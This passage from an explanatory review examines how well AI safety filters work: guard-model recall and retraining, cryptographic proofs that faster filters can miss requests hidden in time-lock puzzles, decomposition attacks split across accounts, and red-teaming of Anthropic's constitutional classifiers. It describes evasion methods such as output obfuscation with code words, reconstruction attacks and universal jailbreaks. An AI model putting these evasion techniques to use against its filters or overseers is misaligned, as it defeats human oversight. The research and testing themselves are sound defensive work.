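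This is strong evidence that bluntness affects Qwen3Guard's verdict separately from what the request is for. But it comes from a single guard, and removing one direction may leave information about harm in the activations. All the steered requests were harmful, so the test doesn't show that blunt wording would get a harmless request blocked.

### Why stacking filters recovered little

An operator can run several filters and block a prompt if any of them flags it, but the false alarms then add up. With each filter set to flag 1% of harmless prompts, Karne's best pair missed 108 of the 344 requests. Together the two flagged 1.8% of harmless prompts, and gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed 116 when set to flag the same share. Keeping a pair's total at 1% requires higher thresholds for both filters. The best pair then missed 163, more than the 153 that gpt-oss-safeguard missed by itself, and a stack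 of all seven filters missed 184. Averaging two filters' scores beat the best single filter for only one of 21 pairs, which missed 133.

Karne blames a shared blind spot, and 15 of the 21 pairs did miss requests together more often than chance would predict. But that can't be the whole explanation, because even if the best pair's misses had been unrelated, it would have missed about 149 requests, only four fewer than gpt-oss-safeguard alone. That pair disappoints mostly because its two filters have to share a small allowance of false alarms.

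Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, studied how much safeguards' failures overlap under attack. Their program kept adjusting its prompts to get past each of seven safeguards around an older open-weight model. The safeguards tended to fail on the same requests. However, two separate runs of the attack with no safeguard also succeeded on much the same requests, with a correlation of 0.62, and no pair of safeguards had a correlation distinguishably above that. Some requests are easier to get answered than others, and this accounted for about 71% of the association among the safeguards other than the guard model, so filters can fail on the same requests without sharing a flaw.

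The guard model provided nearly all of that stack's protection, cutting the attack success rate from 74% to 3% by itself. It probably did much better than Karne's guards because the attack added text around each harmful request without changing the request's wording. The rate was 19% against a second attack, which rewrote its prompts, even though the attacker had a thirtieth of the computing budget.

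### Retraining on all three wordings

If a guard has learned to rely on explicit wording, training it on different examples might fix that. Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on 450 of the harmful requests and tested it on the other 197, resetting the threshold each time to give a false positive rate of 1%. The table's second column covers the 105 test requests that Gemma answered in their indirect form. The last column gives average recall on 24 other collections of harmful prompts.

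| Extra training for Qwen3Guard | Recall on answered requests | Harmless indirect requests flagged | Safe XSTest prompts flagged | Recall on other collections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 44% |
| Harmful requests in their original wording | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 46% |
| Harmful requests in three wordings | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% | 64% |
| Harmful and harmless requests in three wordings | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% | 55% |
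| The same, with harmless uses of alarming words and a penalty | 88% | 1.1% | 4.8% | 52% |

Training the guard on three wordings of only the harmful requests nearly closed the gap, but it then flagged 16% of harmless requests in indirect wording. Every indirectly worded request in its training data was labelled "unsafe", so it had learned a new shortcut, which was to treat indirect wording as a sign of harm. Adding harmless requests in the same three wordings reduced these false alarms to 1.1%, with recall at 89%.

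The remaining problem is that the retrained guard flags more harmless prompts that contain alarming words, such as a programmer's question about killing a process. It flagged 9.4% of the safe XSTest prompts, up from 0.4%. Karne added 1,350 safe prompts that resemble harmful ones, taken from OR-Bench, to the training data, but this barely reduced the false alarms and wiped out the gain on the other collections. OR-Bench prompts are mostly indirect and touch on harmful subjects, and the guard apparently learned to allow prompts in that style even when the request was harmful.

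A better remedy was to add harmless requests containing alarming words, also worded three ways. Karne combined this with a penalty for changing the guard's earlier verdicts on harmless text. False alarms on XSTest fell to 4.8%, but recall on prompts that use persuasion fell from 36% to 23%. Llama Guard 3 improved similarly, from 5% to about 90% of answered requests, but with more false alarms. It flagged 30% of the safe XSTest prompts after training on both kinds of request, and 13% with the extra examples and the penalty.

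The 89% probably overstates what the repair would achieve elsewhere. The same language model wrote the training and test versions, so the guard may partly have learned to recognise that model's style. The rise from 44% to 55% on the other collections is a better guide to how the guard would handle unfamiliar wording. Karne also didn't test the retrained guard against an attacker who could adapt to it, the method Nasr and colleagues used to break most of the defences they tested. All the requests were single messages in English. Few of the most dangerous subjects remained, because Karne dropped 29 requests, mostly about biology, that Claude refused to rewrite.

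Karne's test also gave the guards only the prompt. A product may also check the answer, as Anthropic's constitutional classifiers do, and useful harmful instructions can be explicit even when the question was not.

### Why the studies disagree

Xin and colleagues' detection rates include attacks that would have failed anyway. AutoDAN, one of the ten attacks, succeeded on only 17% of requests to an unfiltered Llama 2, and o3 flagged practically all of its prompts, so more than four fifths of those detections prevented nothing. Xin and colleagues also noticed something close to Karne's result. The two Llama models were harder to jailbreak than the others, but the attacks that succeeded on them tended to be harder to detect.

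The Jev study counted answers, so redundant catches don't inflate its result. Recall can also be calculated from its figures using Karne's method. Jev blocked 510 of the 527 harmful prompts that the small model answered on its own (96.8%) and 188 of the 193 that it refused (97.4%), so the two rates are almost the same.

The main reason is probably the model behind the filter. Qwen2.5-1.5B answered nearly three quarters of the harmful prompts without any rewording, so Jev could prevent many answers by blocking prompts that were easy to detect. Gemma refuses almost all blunt requests, so those left for a filter to stop are mostly the softly worded ones, which are hardest for guards to detect. Jev also had a looser threshold for blocking. It blocked 9.6% of the safe XSTest prompts, while Karne's four guards flagged between 0% and 4% before any retraining.

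A filter that is very useful for one model can therefore be nearly useless for another. Llama Guard 3 flagged about 600 of Karne's 647 blunt requests, which would look excellent on an ordinary test, but Gemma would have answered only six of them without a filter.

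## A proof that some models cannot be protected by a weaker filter

Karne repaired much of Qwen3Guard's weakness by retraining it on better examples. But for some possible models, no amount of retraining the filter would be enough. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) used cryptography to prove this in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. Their proof is about harmful requests hidden so well that a fast filter can't find them in the time it has. An older argument is about harmful tasks that a user splits into innocent questions, in which even a slow, careful filter would find nothing harmful.

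### The model, the filter and the innocent prompts

The proof concerns a powerful model, M, which gives harmful answers to some prompts, and a filter that checks prompts before they reach M. While training the filter, its developer can try any number of prompts on M. Once in use, the filter cannot read M's weights, and it runs much faster than M. The difference in speed is realistic, because a guard model as large as the main model would be slow and expensive. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), the conference version of the paper, gives the example of Llama Guard 4, which has about 12 billion parameters, far fewer than GPT-5.

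A filter could stop every harmful prompt by blocking everything. To rule this out, Ball and colleagues add G, a generator of innocent prompts that imitates ordinary users, and require the filter to pass nearly all of G's prompts. G must also produce a great variety of prompts.

Theorem 1 states that for any such G there is a model M′ and an attacker's generator G′ with two properties. Prompts from G′ get harmful answers from M′, and no filter that runs much faster than M′ can tell them from G's innocent prompts. Let m be a harmful request, z′ a prompt from G′ that hides it, and z an innocent prompt from G. Then

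$$M'(z') \approx M(m)$$

$$\left|\Pr[F \text{ blocks } z'] - \Pr[F \text{ blocks } z]\right| \le \delta$$

The first line means that M′ answers the hidden request much as M would answer the open one. The second line holds for every fast enough filter F. In it, δ is a small number that shrinks as the cryptographic keys get longer. M′ also answers almost all of G's prompts exactly as M does, so testing it on ordinary questions would reveal nothing unusual.

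The second line means that the filter blocks hidden requests at almost the same rate as innocent prompts from G. If an operator accepts a false positive rate of 1% on G's prompts, the filter will catch barely more than 1% of the hidden requests. To catch 90% of them, it would have to block about 90% of the innocent prompts too. Retraining wouldn't help, because any change that made the filter stricter would raise both rates together.

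### Time-lock puzzles

The hiding place is a time-lock puzzle, which keeps a message secret until someone has done a set amount of computing. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner proposed the best-known kind in 1996. The maker multiplies two secret prime numbers, p and q, to get n, and chooses a starting number r. The solver, who sees only n and r, has to work out

$$r^{2^t} \bmod n$$

This means squaring r, keeping the remainder after division by n, squaring that, and so on, t times. Each step needs the result of the one before, so using more computers doesn't make it faster. The maker can take a shortcut, because anyone who knows p and q can replace the huge exponent 2^t with its remainder after division by (p−1)(q−1).

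Suppose p is 5, q is 11, r is 2 and t is a million. The solver has to start with 2 and square a million times, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 55 each time. The maker works out that 2 to the power of a million leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by 40, so they only need to calculate 2^16, which takes four squarings. Both get 31, and this solution serves as the key to the hidden message. Real puzzles use primes hundreds of digits long because 55 is easy to factor.

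Theorem 1 assumes that solvers have no shortcut of their own, which nobody has proved. A large enough quantum computer could provide one by finding the primes. Cryptographers have designed other time-lock puzzles that may withstand quantum computers, but the full proof uses the 1996 puzzle, and Ball and colleagues leave open whether it would work with the others.

### Why the filter misses the hidden request

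Suppose M′ can spend a minute on each prompt and the filter only a second. The attacker locks a harmful request in a puzzle that takes most of a minute to solve. With some extra work, the attacker can make the puzzle look like a string of random digits.

Programs that generate text also use random digits, to choose between words that would fit. G′ uses the puzzle's digits instead to produce an ordinary prompt, such as a question about pruning gooseberries. M′ recovers the digits from the choice of words, solves the puzzle and answers the request inside. If it finds no puzzle, it answers the prompt as written.

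The filter has to decide long before it could solve the puzzle. If it could still detect prompts with something hidden in them, it could also quickly tell a locked puzzle from random digits, which the assumption about time-lock puzzles rules out. The wording doesn't reveal the hidden content either, because the prompt is an ordinary question about pruning. The filter can only pass the prompt or block innocent questions like it. Blocking them might be tolerable if G imitated only a few gardeners, but the theorem also holds for a G that imitates the whole range of ordinary users.

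### Shared keys, public keys and output filters

The 2025 paper has three more theorems about filters that block text, each with a different arrangement.

| Theorem | What the attacker has | Filters covered | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No key | Prompt filters much faster than the model | Time-lock puzzles exist |
| 2 | A secret key shared with the model | All polynomial-time prompt filters | One-way functions exist |
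| 3 | The model's public key, which the filter also has | All polynomial-time prompt filters | Public-key encryption exists |
| 4 | A model whose answers hide the harm | Efficient output filters, even slower than the model | Time-lock puzzles exist |

A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message with a published key, but only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt it. A polynomial-time filter is one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the key's length, so it can be far more powerful than the model.

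Theorems 2 and 3 therefore cover stronger filters than Theorem 1 and need weaker assumptions. But they apply only if someone has put a key in the model that decrypts the attacker's messages, so they matter most to an operator who runs a model from a supplier it doesn't trust.

Theorem 4 covers filters that read both the prompt and the answer. Ball and colleagues construct a model whose answers look exactly like safe ones, and a measure of harm that rates those answers as harmful. Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026) point out in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* that the model and this measure in effect communicate through a hidden channel. The proof also requires that the filter cannot compute harm, since otherwise that computation would itself be a filter.

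Theorem 4 therefore has little bearing on plainly worded instructions for making a nerve agent, which a filter can recognise from the text. It is more relevant to answers whose harm appears only when someone acts on them. Ball and colleagues give the example of a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that a company exclude certain clients.

### How far the result reaches

The title of Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) goes further than the theorems. Theorem 1 proves that some models cannot be protected by a much faster filter, by constructing a model with a special mode for finding and solving puzzles. Ball and colleagues accept that this behaviour may be "contrived". They don't show that any commercial model has such a mode, and a model without one would simply answer the question about pruning.

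The full theorem also sets a demanding standard for "much faster". If M′ takes about t steps, the theorem covers only filters that take far fewer than t^ε steps, where ε is some number between 0 and 1. If ε were one half and the model took a trillion steps, the theorem would cover only filters that took far fewer than a million. It would not cover a guard model that did a hundredth of the model's work, which would take ten billion steps. The 2026 version concludes that filtering needs about as much computing as the model itself, but that would require a stronger assumption about the puzzles.

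Ball and colleagues give two main replies to the charge that their model is contrived. One is that an outside body that cannot inspect models needs a filter that works on all of them, so a single counterexample shows that the body can't have a guarantee. This seems right to the extent that the body wants a guarantee.

Their other reply is that flaws in cryptography that looked artificial have later caused real damage. In 2016, an attacker stole over $60 million through programs on the Ethereum blockchain, using a flaw that people had regarded as a theoretical edge case. This is a good reason not to dismiss the theorem, but we can't infer from one theft how often such flaws cause damage.

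Cruder attacks already exploit the same gap in computing power. Quanta Magazine reports that Jaiden Fairoze and colleagues got disguised requests past the filters of Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, because the models could decode the requests and the filters couldn't. Ball and colleagues also found that two small guard models let through more jailbreak prompts in disguise than in plain text. But the disguised text in these attacks looks strange, so a filter can block it without decoding it, while blocking few innocent users. The hidden requests in Theorem 1 don't stand out in this way. Leading models also recognise some disguises, as Dhahbi and Thimmaraju found with replaced letters.

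Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, looked for a practical limit by giving filters increasing amounts of computing power. The rate of harmful answers fell, then levelled off above zero. However, they identified harmful answers by keywords, so some of the answers still counted as harmful may have been harmless.

Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, gives a separate proof that doesn't depend on the filter's speed. It adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that no fixed set of mathematical rules can prove every mathematical truth, and concludes that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every prompt. However, the unprovable statement in the proof is about the length of the shortest program that outputs a given prompt. A filter can block a prompt without knowing that length, so it is doubtful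 that the conclusion follows.

Vassilev works at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which announced the result in June 2026. In *Mathematical Proof Supports Transition to a Continuous-Monitor-and-Update Security Model...*, NIST advises continually searching for new jailbreaks, updating the guardrails and preparing to recover quickly when a jailbreak succeeds. This advice is sensible whether or not the proof works. Its aim is to make finding a new jailbreak take more resources than attackers have.

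### Stronger filters and filters that look inside

A filter with as much computing time as M′ could solve the puzzle itself. Ball and colleagues object that the operator would then have two equally powerful systems and might as well use the filter to answer the questions. Someone would also have to make sure the filter was safe. An operator might still want one model for answering and another for judging, but this could roughly double the cost. Sending the large filter only the prompts that a small filter flags would save money, but the small filter would let the hidden request through because it doesn't look suspicious.

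A probe that reads the model's internals might detect the harmful request with less compute, because it wouldn't need to solve the puzzle again. M′ has to unlock the request before answering it, so at some point the request exists in readable form inside the model. Theorem 1 doesn't rule out such a probe, and Anthropic's constitutional classifiers already use probes alongside checks on the text.

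*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) concludes that a probe faces the same difficulty as a filter that reads the prompt, because an efficient program computes the activations from the prompt. But this overlooks that the model may have information the filter lacks. If the weights contain a secret key, the model can use it to compute the activations, and a probe can read the result without having the key.

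Even a filter with access to the model's internals may miss a harmful request, because a probe has to be trained to recognise the request and a dishonest developer could try to make that hard. Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* describes how a company could put a backdoor in a system it builds for a client and sell the key to the highest bidder.

### Harmful tasks made of innocent questions

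Someone who wants to steal a neighbour's gooseberries could ask a chatbot when the fruit ripens, how to pick it quickly without getting scratched, and how long it keeps. A gardener might ask the same questions in the same words. A filter that judges each prompt separately has to treat the gardener and the thief alike, so it will be wrong about one of them. More computing power doesn't help, because the prompt doesn't contain what they intend to do.

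Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, call this a mosaic prompt. One of their examples is ransomware, a program that encrypts a victim's files so that an attacker can demand payment for access to them. Each of the program's functions can be harmless on its own, and a user can request each one in a new conversation.

They also acknowledge that the method works only if the attacker knows how to divide the task and combine the answers, and such an attacker may have little left to learn. In the extreme case, a model that will write any letter of the alphabet hasn't revealed every secret those letters could spell, because the attacker would need to know the secret already to ask for the right letters.

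A weaker model without safeguards can do some of the dividing and combining. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, tested this on 50 hard biology questions that safety-trained models tend to refuse. A small open-weight model split each question into parts that looked harmless, sent the parts to a stronger model and combined the answers. The table shows how many questions this method answered correctly after the small model was trained to split them well.

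| Stronger model | Asked directly | Split into parts | Best other jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 50.6% | 18.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.0% | 46.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 82.0% | 88.7% |

Splitting the questions helped most with the models that refused most. The gain in knowledge is smaller than it appears from the first two columns, because the questions were multiple-choice and a refusal counted as a wrong answer, while a guess was sometimes right. But GPT-5, which resisted the other jailbreaks fairly well, still gave substantial help when the questions were split.

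### Watching conversations and accounts

The natural response is to judge requests together. Brown and colleagues describe people who used language models to apply for remote jobs under false identities. Requests for cover letters and interview answers are ordinary, so the fraud became visible only across many conversations. They recommend keeping a record of each user's requests and blocking the user once the record points to misuse. Their early results were promising, but an attacker can spread the requests over several accounts.

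Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, studied what happens when the provider cannot link those accounts. If it can't distinguish the attacker's requests from innocent ones for the same information, it blocks both at the same rate, b. If it decides on each request independently, a task in n parts gets through with probability

$$(1-b)^n$$

Sun and colleagues' tasks had about four parts on average. If the provider blocks 1% of requests like these parts, a four-part task succeeds 96% of the time. To reduce that success rate to 10%, the provider would have to block about 44% of the innocent requests as well.

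A provider can do better if it has some information about who is asking. For example, if ordinary users have established accounts and attackers use new ones, it can be stricter with new accounts. Sun and colleagues proved that this can work against an attacker who follows a fixed plan and never retries. But it fails at any fixed low false-alarm rate if the attacker can keep trying and learn from which requests get blocked.

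They also tested ten monitoring methods on 91 tasks and 11,393 innocent requests for the same help. Each method was allowed to block at most 1% of these requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic, and every one either failed to stop the attacks or exceeded these limits. On kinds of task that were new to the defences, attackers succeeded on the first attempt at least 99% of the time.

These results assume that attackers can keep opening accounts that the provider cannot link to each other. In practice, opening an account may require a payment or a phone number. Sun and colleagues suggest making new identities more costly, linking accounts more reliably or controlling how people use the answers. Stronger identity checks reduce privacy and exclude some people.

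AI agents could make the linking harder. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) describes attacks in which a user or an outside agent spreads the parts of a task over time and sends them to different tools and agents, so that none receives the whole task.

Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating misuse as a security problem, with access controls and monitoring of users. For example, a provider could reserve detailed help with virology for people whose workplace it has checked. It would then have evidence about the person as well as the prompt, though a verified researcher could still misuse the answers. These measures don't work for open-weight models, which people can use without an account.

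## Anthropic's constitutional classifiers: screening prompts, answers and internal signals

Anthropic protects some of its Claude models with filters it calls constitutional classifiers. They cover a few dangerous subjects, chiefly chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The 2025 version checked prompts and answers separately. The 2026 version reads them together and adds a probe, which checks the model's internal signals. The theorem on weaker filters doesn't rule out this kind of filter. Anthropic ran or paid for most of the published tests, and the few independent ones have had mixed results.

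### From written rules to trained filters

The "constitution" is a list of rules in ordinary English that describe allowed and forbidden content. For chemical weapons, for example, the rules allow explaining high-school chemistry but forbid content about acquiring restricted chemicals. Anthropic also gives the example that the rules permit recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

Sharma and colleagues turned these rules into training data. A model without refusal training wrote requests on every subject in the constitution, then wrote harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removed accidental refusals. Sharma and colleagues then had the examples translated, paraphrased and rewritten in the style of known jailbreaks, so that the classifiers would be trained on the same content in many forms. They also gave a model descriptions of known attack techniques and had it write new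 attacks. Finally, they added harmless requests from contractors.

As in Karne's retraining experiment, the harmless examples are meant to stop the classifier from treating a whole style or subject as a sign of danger. Because the rules are written in English, staff can respond to a new threat by editing the constitution and generating new examples, without collecting any by hand.

Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned two language models on this data to act as classifiers. The input classifier labels the whole prompt. It also blocks prompts that try to set up a code for the answer, since a coded answer could get past a filter that checks only the answer.

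The output classifier estimates, after every token, whether the complete answer will turn out to be harmful. It can't wait for the end because users see the answer as the model writes it. Training compares each estimate with the correct label for the full answer, y, which is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{next}} + \sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{BCE}(y, p_k)$$

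Here T is the number of tokens in the answer and $p_k$ is the estimate after k tokens. BCE (binary cross-entropy) is a penalty that grows as the estimate moves away from the label. The other term, weighted by λ, is the ordinary penalty for predicting the next token badly, and it helps keep the classifier from fitting its training examples too closely.

A single high estimate ends the answer, and the system can't undo this. During training, Sharma and colleagues therefore gradually replaced each estimate with the highest one so far. If a harmless answer gets estimates of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, the third now counts as 0.7. A brief false alarm then adds a penalty at every later token, so the classifier learns to avoid false alarms.

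### What the 2025 tests measured

Sharma and colleagues first had people attack a prototype. They invited 405 participants through HackerOne, a company that runs reward programmes for finding security flaws, and counted 183 as active. The participants tried to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten forbidden questions with a single jailbreak, for a reward of up to $15,000. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it, with a range of about 3,200 to 7,400, so Anthropic usually gives the figure as "over 3,000".

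None of the 113 reports they submitted answered all ten questions in even half the detail of an unprotected model. Nine reports answered more than six questions to that standard. When the answers had to match the unprotected model's detail, no report answered more than five. Many of the best reports seem to have scored well because of weaknesses in the grading rather than in the filters. Some participants asked a more innocent question than the one they were given, and others obtained very long answers that gained marks through length alone.

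However, the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. That rate made it unusable as a product, and it also makes the filter's resistance to attack less impressive.

Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version focused on chemical weapons, with smaller classifiers, new thresholds and a longer list of allowed content. They tested it with about 10,000 generated jailbreak prompts, including some that used techniques absent from the training data. The attack success rate was 86% without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. The 86% isn't typical of jailbreaks, because the researchers had discarded prompts that failed even on a model without refusal training.

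This version needed 23.7% more compute than the model alone. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, it raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which is too few to rule out chance. The increase would have been larger for people asking about chemistry. When Sharma and colleagues applied the same method to the prototype's broader set of weapons, the system refused about 1.74% of traffic, so the refusal rate depends a good deal on what the constitution covers.

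They also measured what each layer contributed, using a sample of the prompts that participants had written. The attack success rate was about 16% for a model with no safeguards, 14% with refusal training, 2% with the input classifier added and 0.5% with both classifiers. On these prompts, refusal training lowered the rate only slightly, and the input classifier accounted for most of the reduction. Even the unprotected model had a low rate because participants had often changed the questions so much that the answers no longer contained the forbidden details.

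In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a version of its classifiers meant to block answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Over a week, 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. No one got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and another a borderline one. The successful techniques included role-play and ways of disguising the answer.

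The challenge was easier than a real attack in some respects. An automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though in normal use it could have investigated accounts that kept triggering them. But a real attacker wouldn't have to stop after seven days.

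### Why separate checks missed disguised answers

Anthropic found that its first classifiers were vulnerable to what it calls output obfuscation, in which a user gets the model to disguise forbidden content in its answers. For example, if the constitution forbade all discussion of gooseberries, a user might get the model to call them "paperclips" and then ask for advice. The output classifier would receive only odd tips about paperclips.

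They were also vulnerable to what Anthropic calls reconstruction attacks, in which the user splits a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces and scatters them through a longer text. The model puts the pieces together, but the input classifier may not recognise the request. These attacks resemble the mosaic prompts that Glukhov and colleagues described, except that all the pieces arrive in one conversation, where a better filter could in principle find them.

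Disguises like these can make the model less useful to the attacker. Anthropic found that some of them cut Claude's score on a set of advanced science questions from 74% to as low as 32%. But the drop varied a lot between techniques, so an attacker who kept looking might find one that lowered the score much less.

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it. This deals directly with output obfuscation, because the classifier can see the instruction to say "paperclips" while it reads the tips. It should also help against reconstruction, since the answer reveals the request that was split into pieces. In tests by human attackers, the rate of serious vulnerabilities fell by more than half, but the exchange classifier needed 50% more compute than the pair it replaced.

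### A cheap first stage

Most conversations have nothing to do with weapons, so running a large classifier on all of them wastes compute. Cunningham and colleagues used a small exchange classifier to screen everything and pass suspicious exchanges to a larger one. Many false alarms from the small classifier are acceptable, because each one only uses some extra compute and the user usually never notices. This arrangement used 27.8% as much compute as the old pair of classifiers.

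The version Anthropic built for production uses a linear probe as the first stage. The probe multiplies each of the model's activations by a learned weight and adds up the results. The model has already computed the activations to write its answer, so the probe adds almost no computation. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

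Training the probe took some care. Like the output classifier, it has to give a score after every token, but each training label covers a whole exchange. Suppose a harmful exchange and a harmless one begin with the same fifty words. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% on those words, although nothing harmful has happened yet. Cunningham and colleagues dealt with this by averaging the scores over 16 tokens and giving the penalty at each token t a weight:

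$$w_t = \frac{\exp(\bar z_t/\tau)}{\sum_{j}\exp(\bar z_j/\tau)}$$

Here $\bar z_t$ is the averaged score at token t, and τ controls how strongly training concentrates on the highest scores. Low scores get almost no weight, so the probe can rate the shared opening as harmless without being penalised when the exchange later turns harmful. A high score in a harmless exchange gets a large weight and so a large penalty. The averaging stops a single alarming word from ending an answer.

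Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers whose work they had kept out of the training data. The attack success rate was about 1.4%, almost as low as for a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Combining the probe with that classifier worked better than either alone, and better than combining two classifiers that read text, whose mistakes were more alike.

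This looks like the opposite of Karne's result, in which probes missed the same softly worded requests as other filters and combining them caught few more. The difference may be that Anthropic's filters see the answer as well as the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues also trained their filters on many jailbreaks, while most of Karne's comparisons used guards as their developers released them.

In the finished system, the probe watches every exchange. If its score passes a threshold, the Haiku classifier reads the exchange too, and the system combines their scores:

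$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system refused 0.05% of all traffic, or about one in every 110 exchanges that reached that stage.

### Cheaper, but how much harder to break?

Cunningham and colleagues compared the finished system with its predecessors, including their rebuilt version of the 2025 design. They counted an attack as a serious vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight target questions, each with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answer.

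| System | Compute, relative to the 2025 design | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

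The finished system uses about 40 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. That comparison slightly overstates the improvement, because the exchange classifier used the most compute of the four, but the system still uses about 29 times less than the 2025 design. Anthropic puts the extra compute at roughly 1% of that needed to run Claude Opus 4.

How much refusals fell is less clear. The finished system's 0.05% refusal rate comes from December 2025, when Anthropic ran the classifiers in the background on a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic describes this as an 87% drop from the original system, which had raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. But the rebuilt version of the original system refused only 0.073% of production traffic, and the drop from that rate is about a third. Both intermediate systems refused less than the finished one.

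Human attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and made about 198,000 attempts on the finished system. They found one serious vulnerability, after 30 hours of work, and no attack got sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions. The paper's summary says that no attack produced answers "comparable in detail to an undefended model" on all eight, but the threshold was only half that model's score, so the defence did better than the summary suggests.

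However, the vulnerability rate in the last row is based on that single discovery. If attempts are independent, one success in 198,000 is compatible with a true rate as high as 0.028 per thousand, which is above every rate in the table. Anthropic also changed the rewards and half of the target questions between some of the campaigns. The evidence is strong that the finished system needs much less compute than the earlier ones, but weak that it is harder to break than the two versions just before it.

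### Probes at Google and topic filters at OpenAI

Google also uses probes in production to catch people using its Gemini models for cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the work behind them. Requests for help with cyberattacks are hard to filter because a request to break into a system often looks much like a request to defend one, and both look like ordinary programming.

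The main difficulty was prompt length. Probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, and training on long prompts cost over ten times as much. One cause is that some probes average their scores over the whole prompt, so 20 harmful tokens in a document of 10,000 barely change the average. Kramár and colleagues got better results from probes that use the highest-scoring token or short stretch of text.

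They also combined a probe with a language model. The system uses the probe's classification when its score falls below a low threshold or above a high one, and sends the remaining prompts to the language model. It sent about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash and made fewer errors than Flash did when classifying every prompt, at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the margin of error was wide.

The probes in Google's study did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt. This is a reason to be cautious about Anthropic's argument that its probes are harder to fool because an attacker can't easily manipulate a model's internal activations. The two systems differ, since Google's study covered only prompts and a different subject, but an attacker doesn't need precise control of the activations to find wording that gets a low score.

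OpenAI also screens in stages, but according to Cunningham and colleagues, its first stage checks for a topic, such as biology, instead of signs of a jailbreak. Detecting a topic is easier because it doesn't require judging intent, but it also means that harmless questions, such as biology homework, are sent to the second stage.

### Partial jailbreaks and narrow subjects

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, was disappointed that Anthropic's first test counted only universal jailbreaks. He thought a technique that worked on some of the questions would also reveal a worrying gap.

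Sharma and colleagues chose the strict definition with beginners in mind, and they illustrate their reasoning with a simple model in which an attacker has a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step, based on their most successful participant. If a process has ten independent steps and every one needs a detailed answer, the chance of getting them all is

$$0.6^{10} \approx 0.006$$

or about 0.6%. This is a reasonable argument about beginners. It is much weaker for a trained chemist who is stuck on one step and needs one answer. The questions also varied a lot in difficulty: the most resistant one fell in four reports and the easiest in more than 30. Someone who needed only the easiest answer would have found the prototype far less secure than the headline result suggests.

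The classifiers also protect only the subjects they were trained on. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gives an idea of how much this matters. Davies's team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, took about five hours to get one unnamed model to help with biological misuse, and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. The team had broken every model it had tried. Davies thought recent improvements came mostly from targeted work by developers, such as adding classifiers, and only slightly from models becoming more capable.

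### Tests by outsiders

People outside the reward programme have had more success against the classifiers than those inside it. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that other experts found universal jailbreaks in the two-stage version that preceded the probe. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, US and UK government testers also found universal jailbreaks in earlier versions, and Anthropic used them to improve its filters.

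In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's paper *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported an automated attack that produced universal jailbreaks against the constitutional classifiers. Anthropic agreed that these jailbreaks would have met its own standard. The attack took months of expert work to develop, and Anthropic built the classifiers mainly to stop people with less skill and time. Still, thousands of hours of testing without finding a universal jailbreak evidently don't show that none exists.

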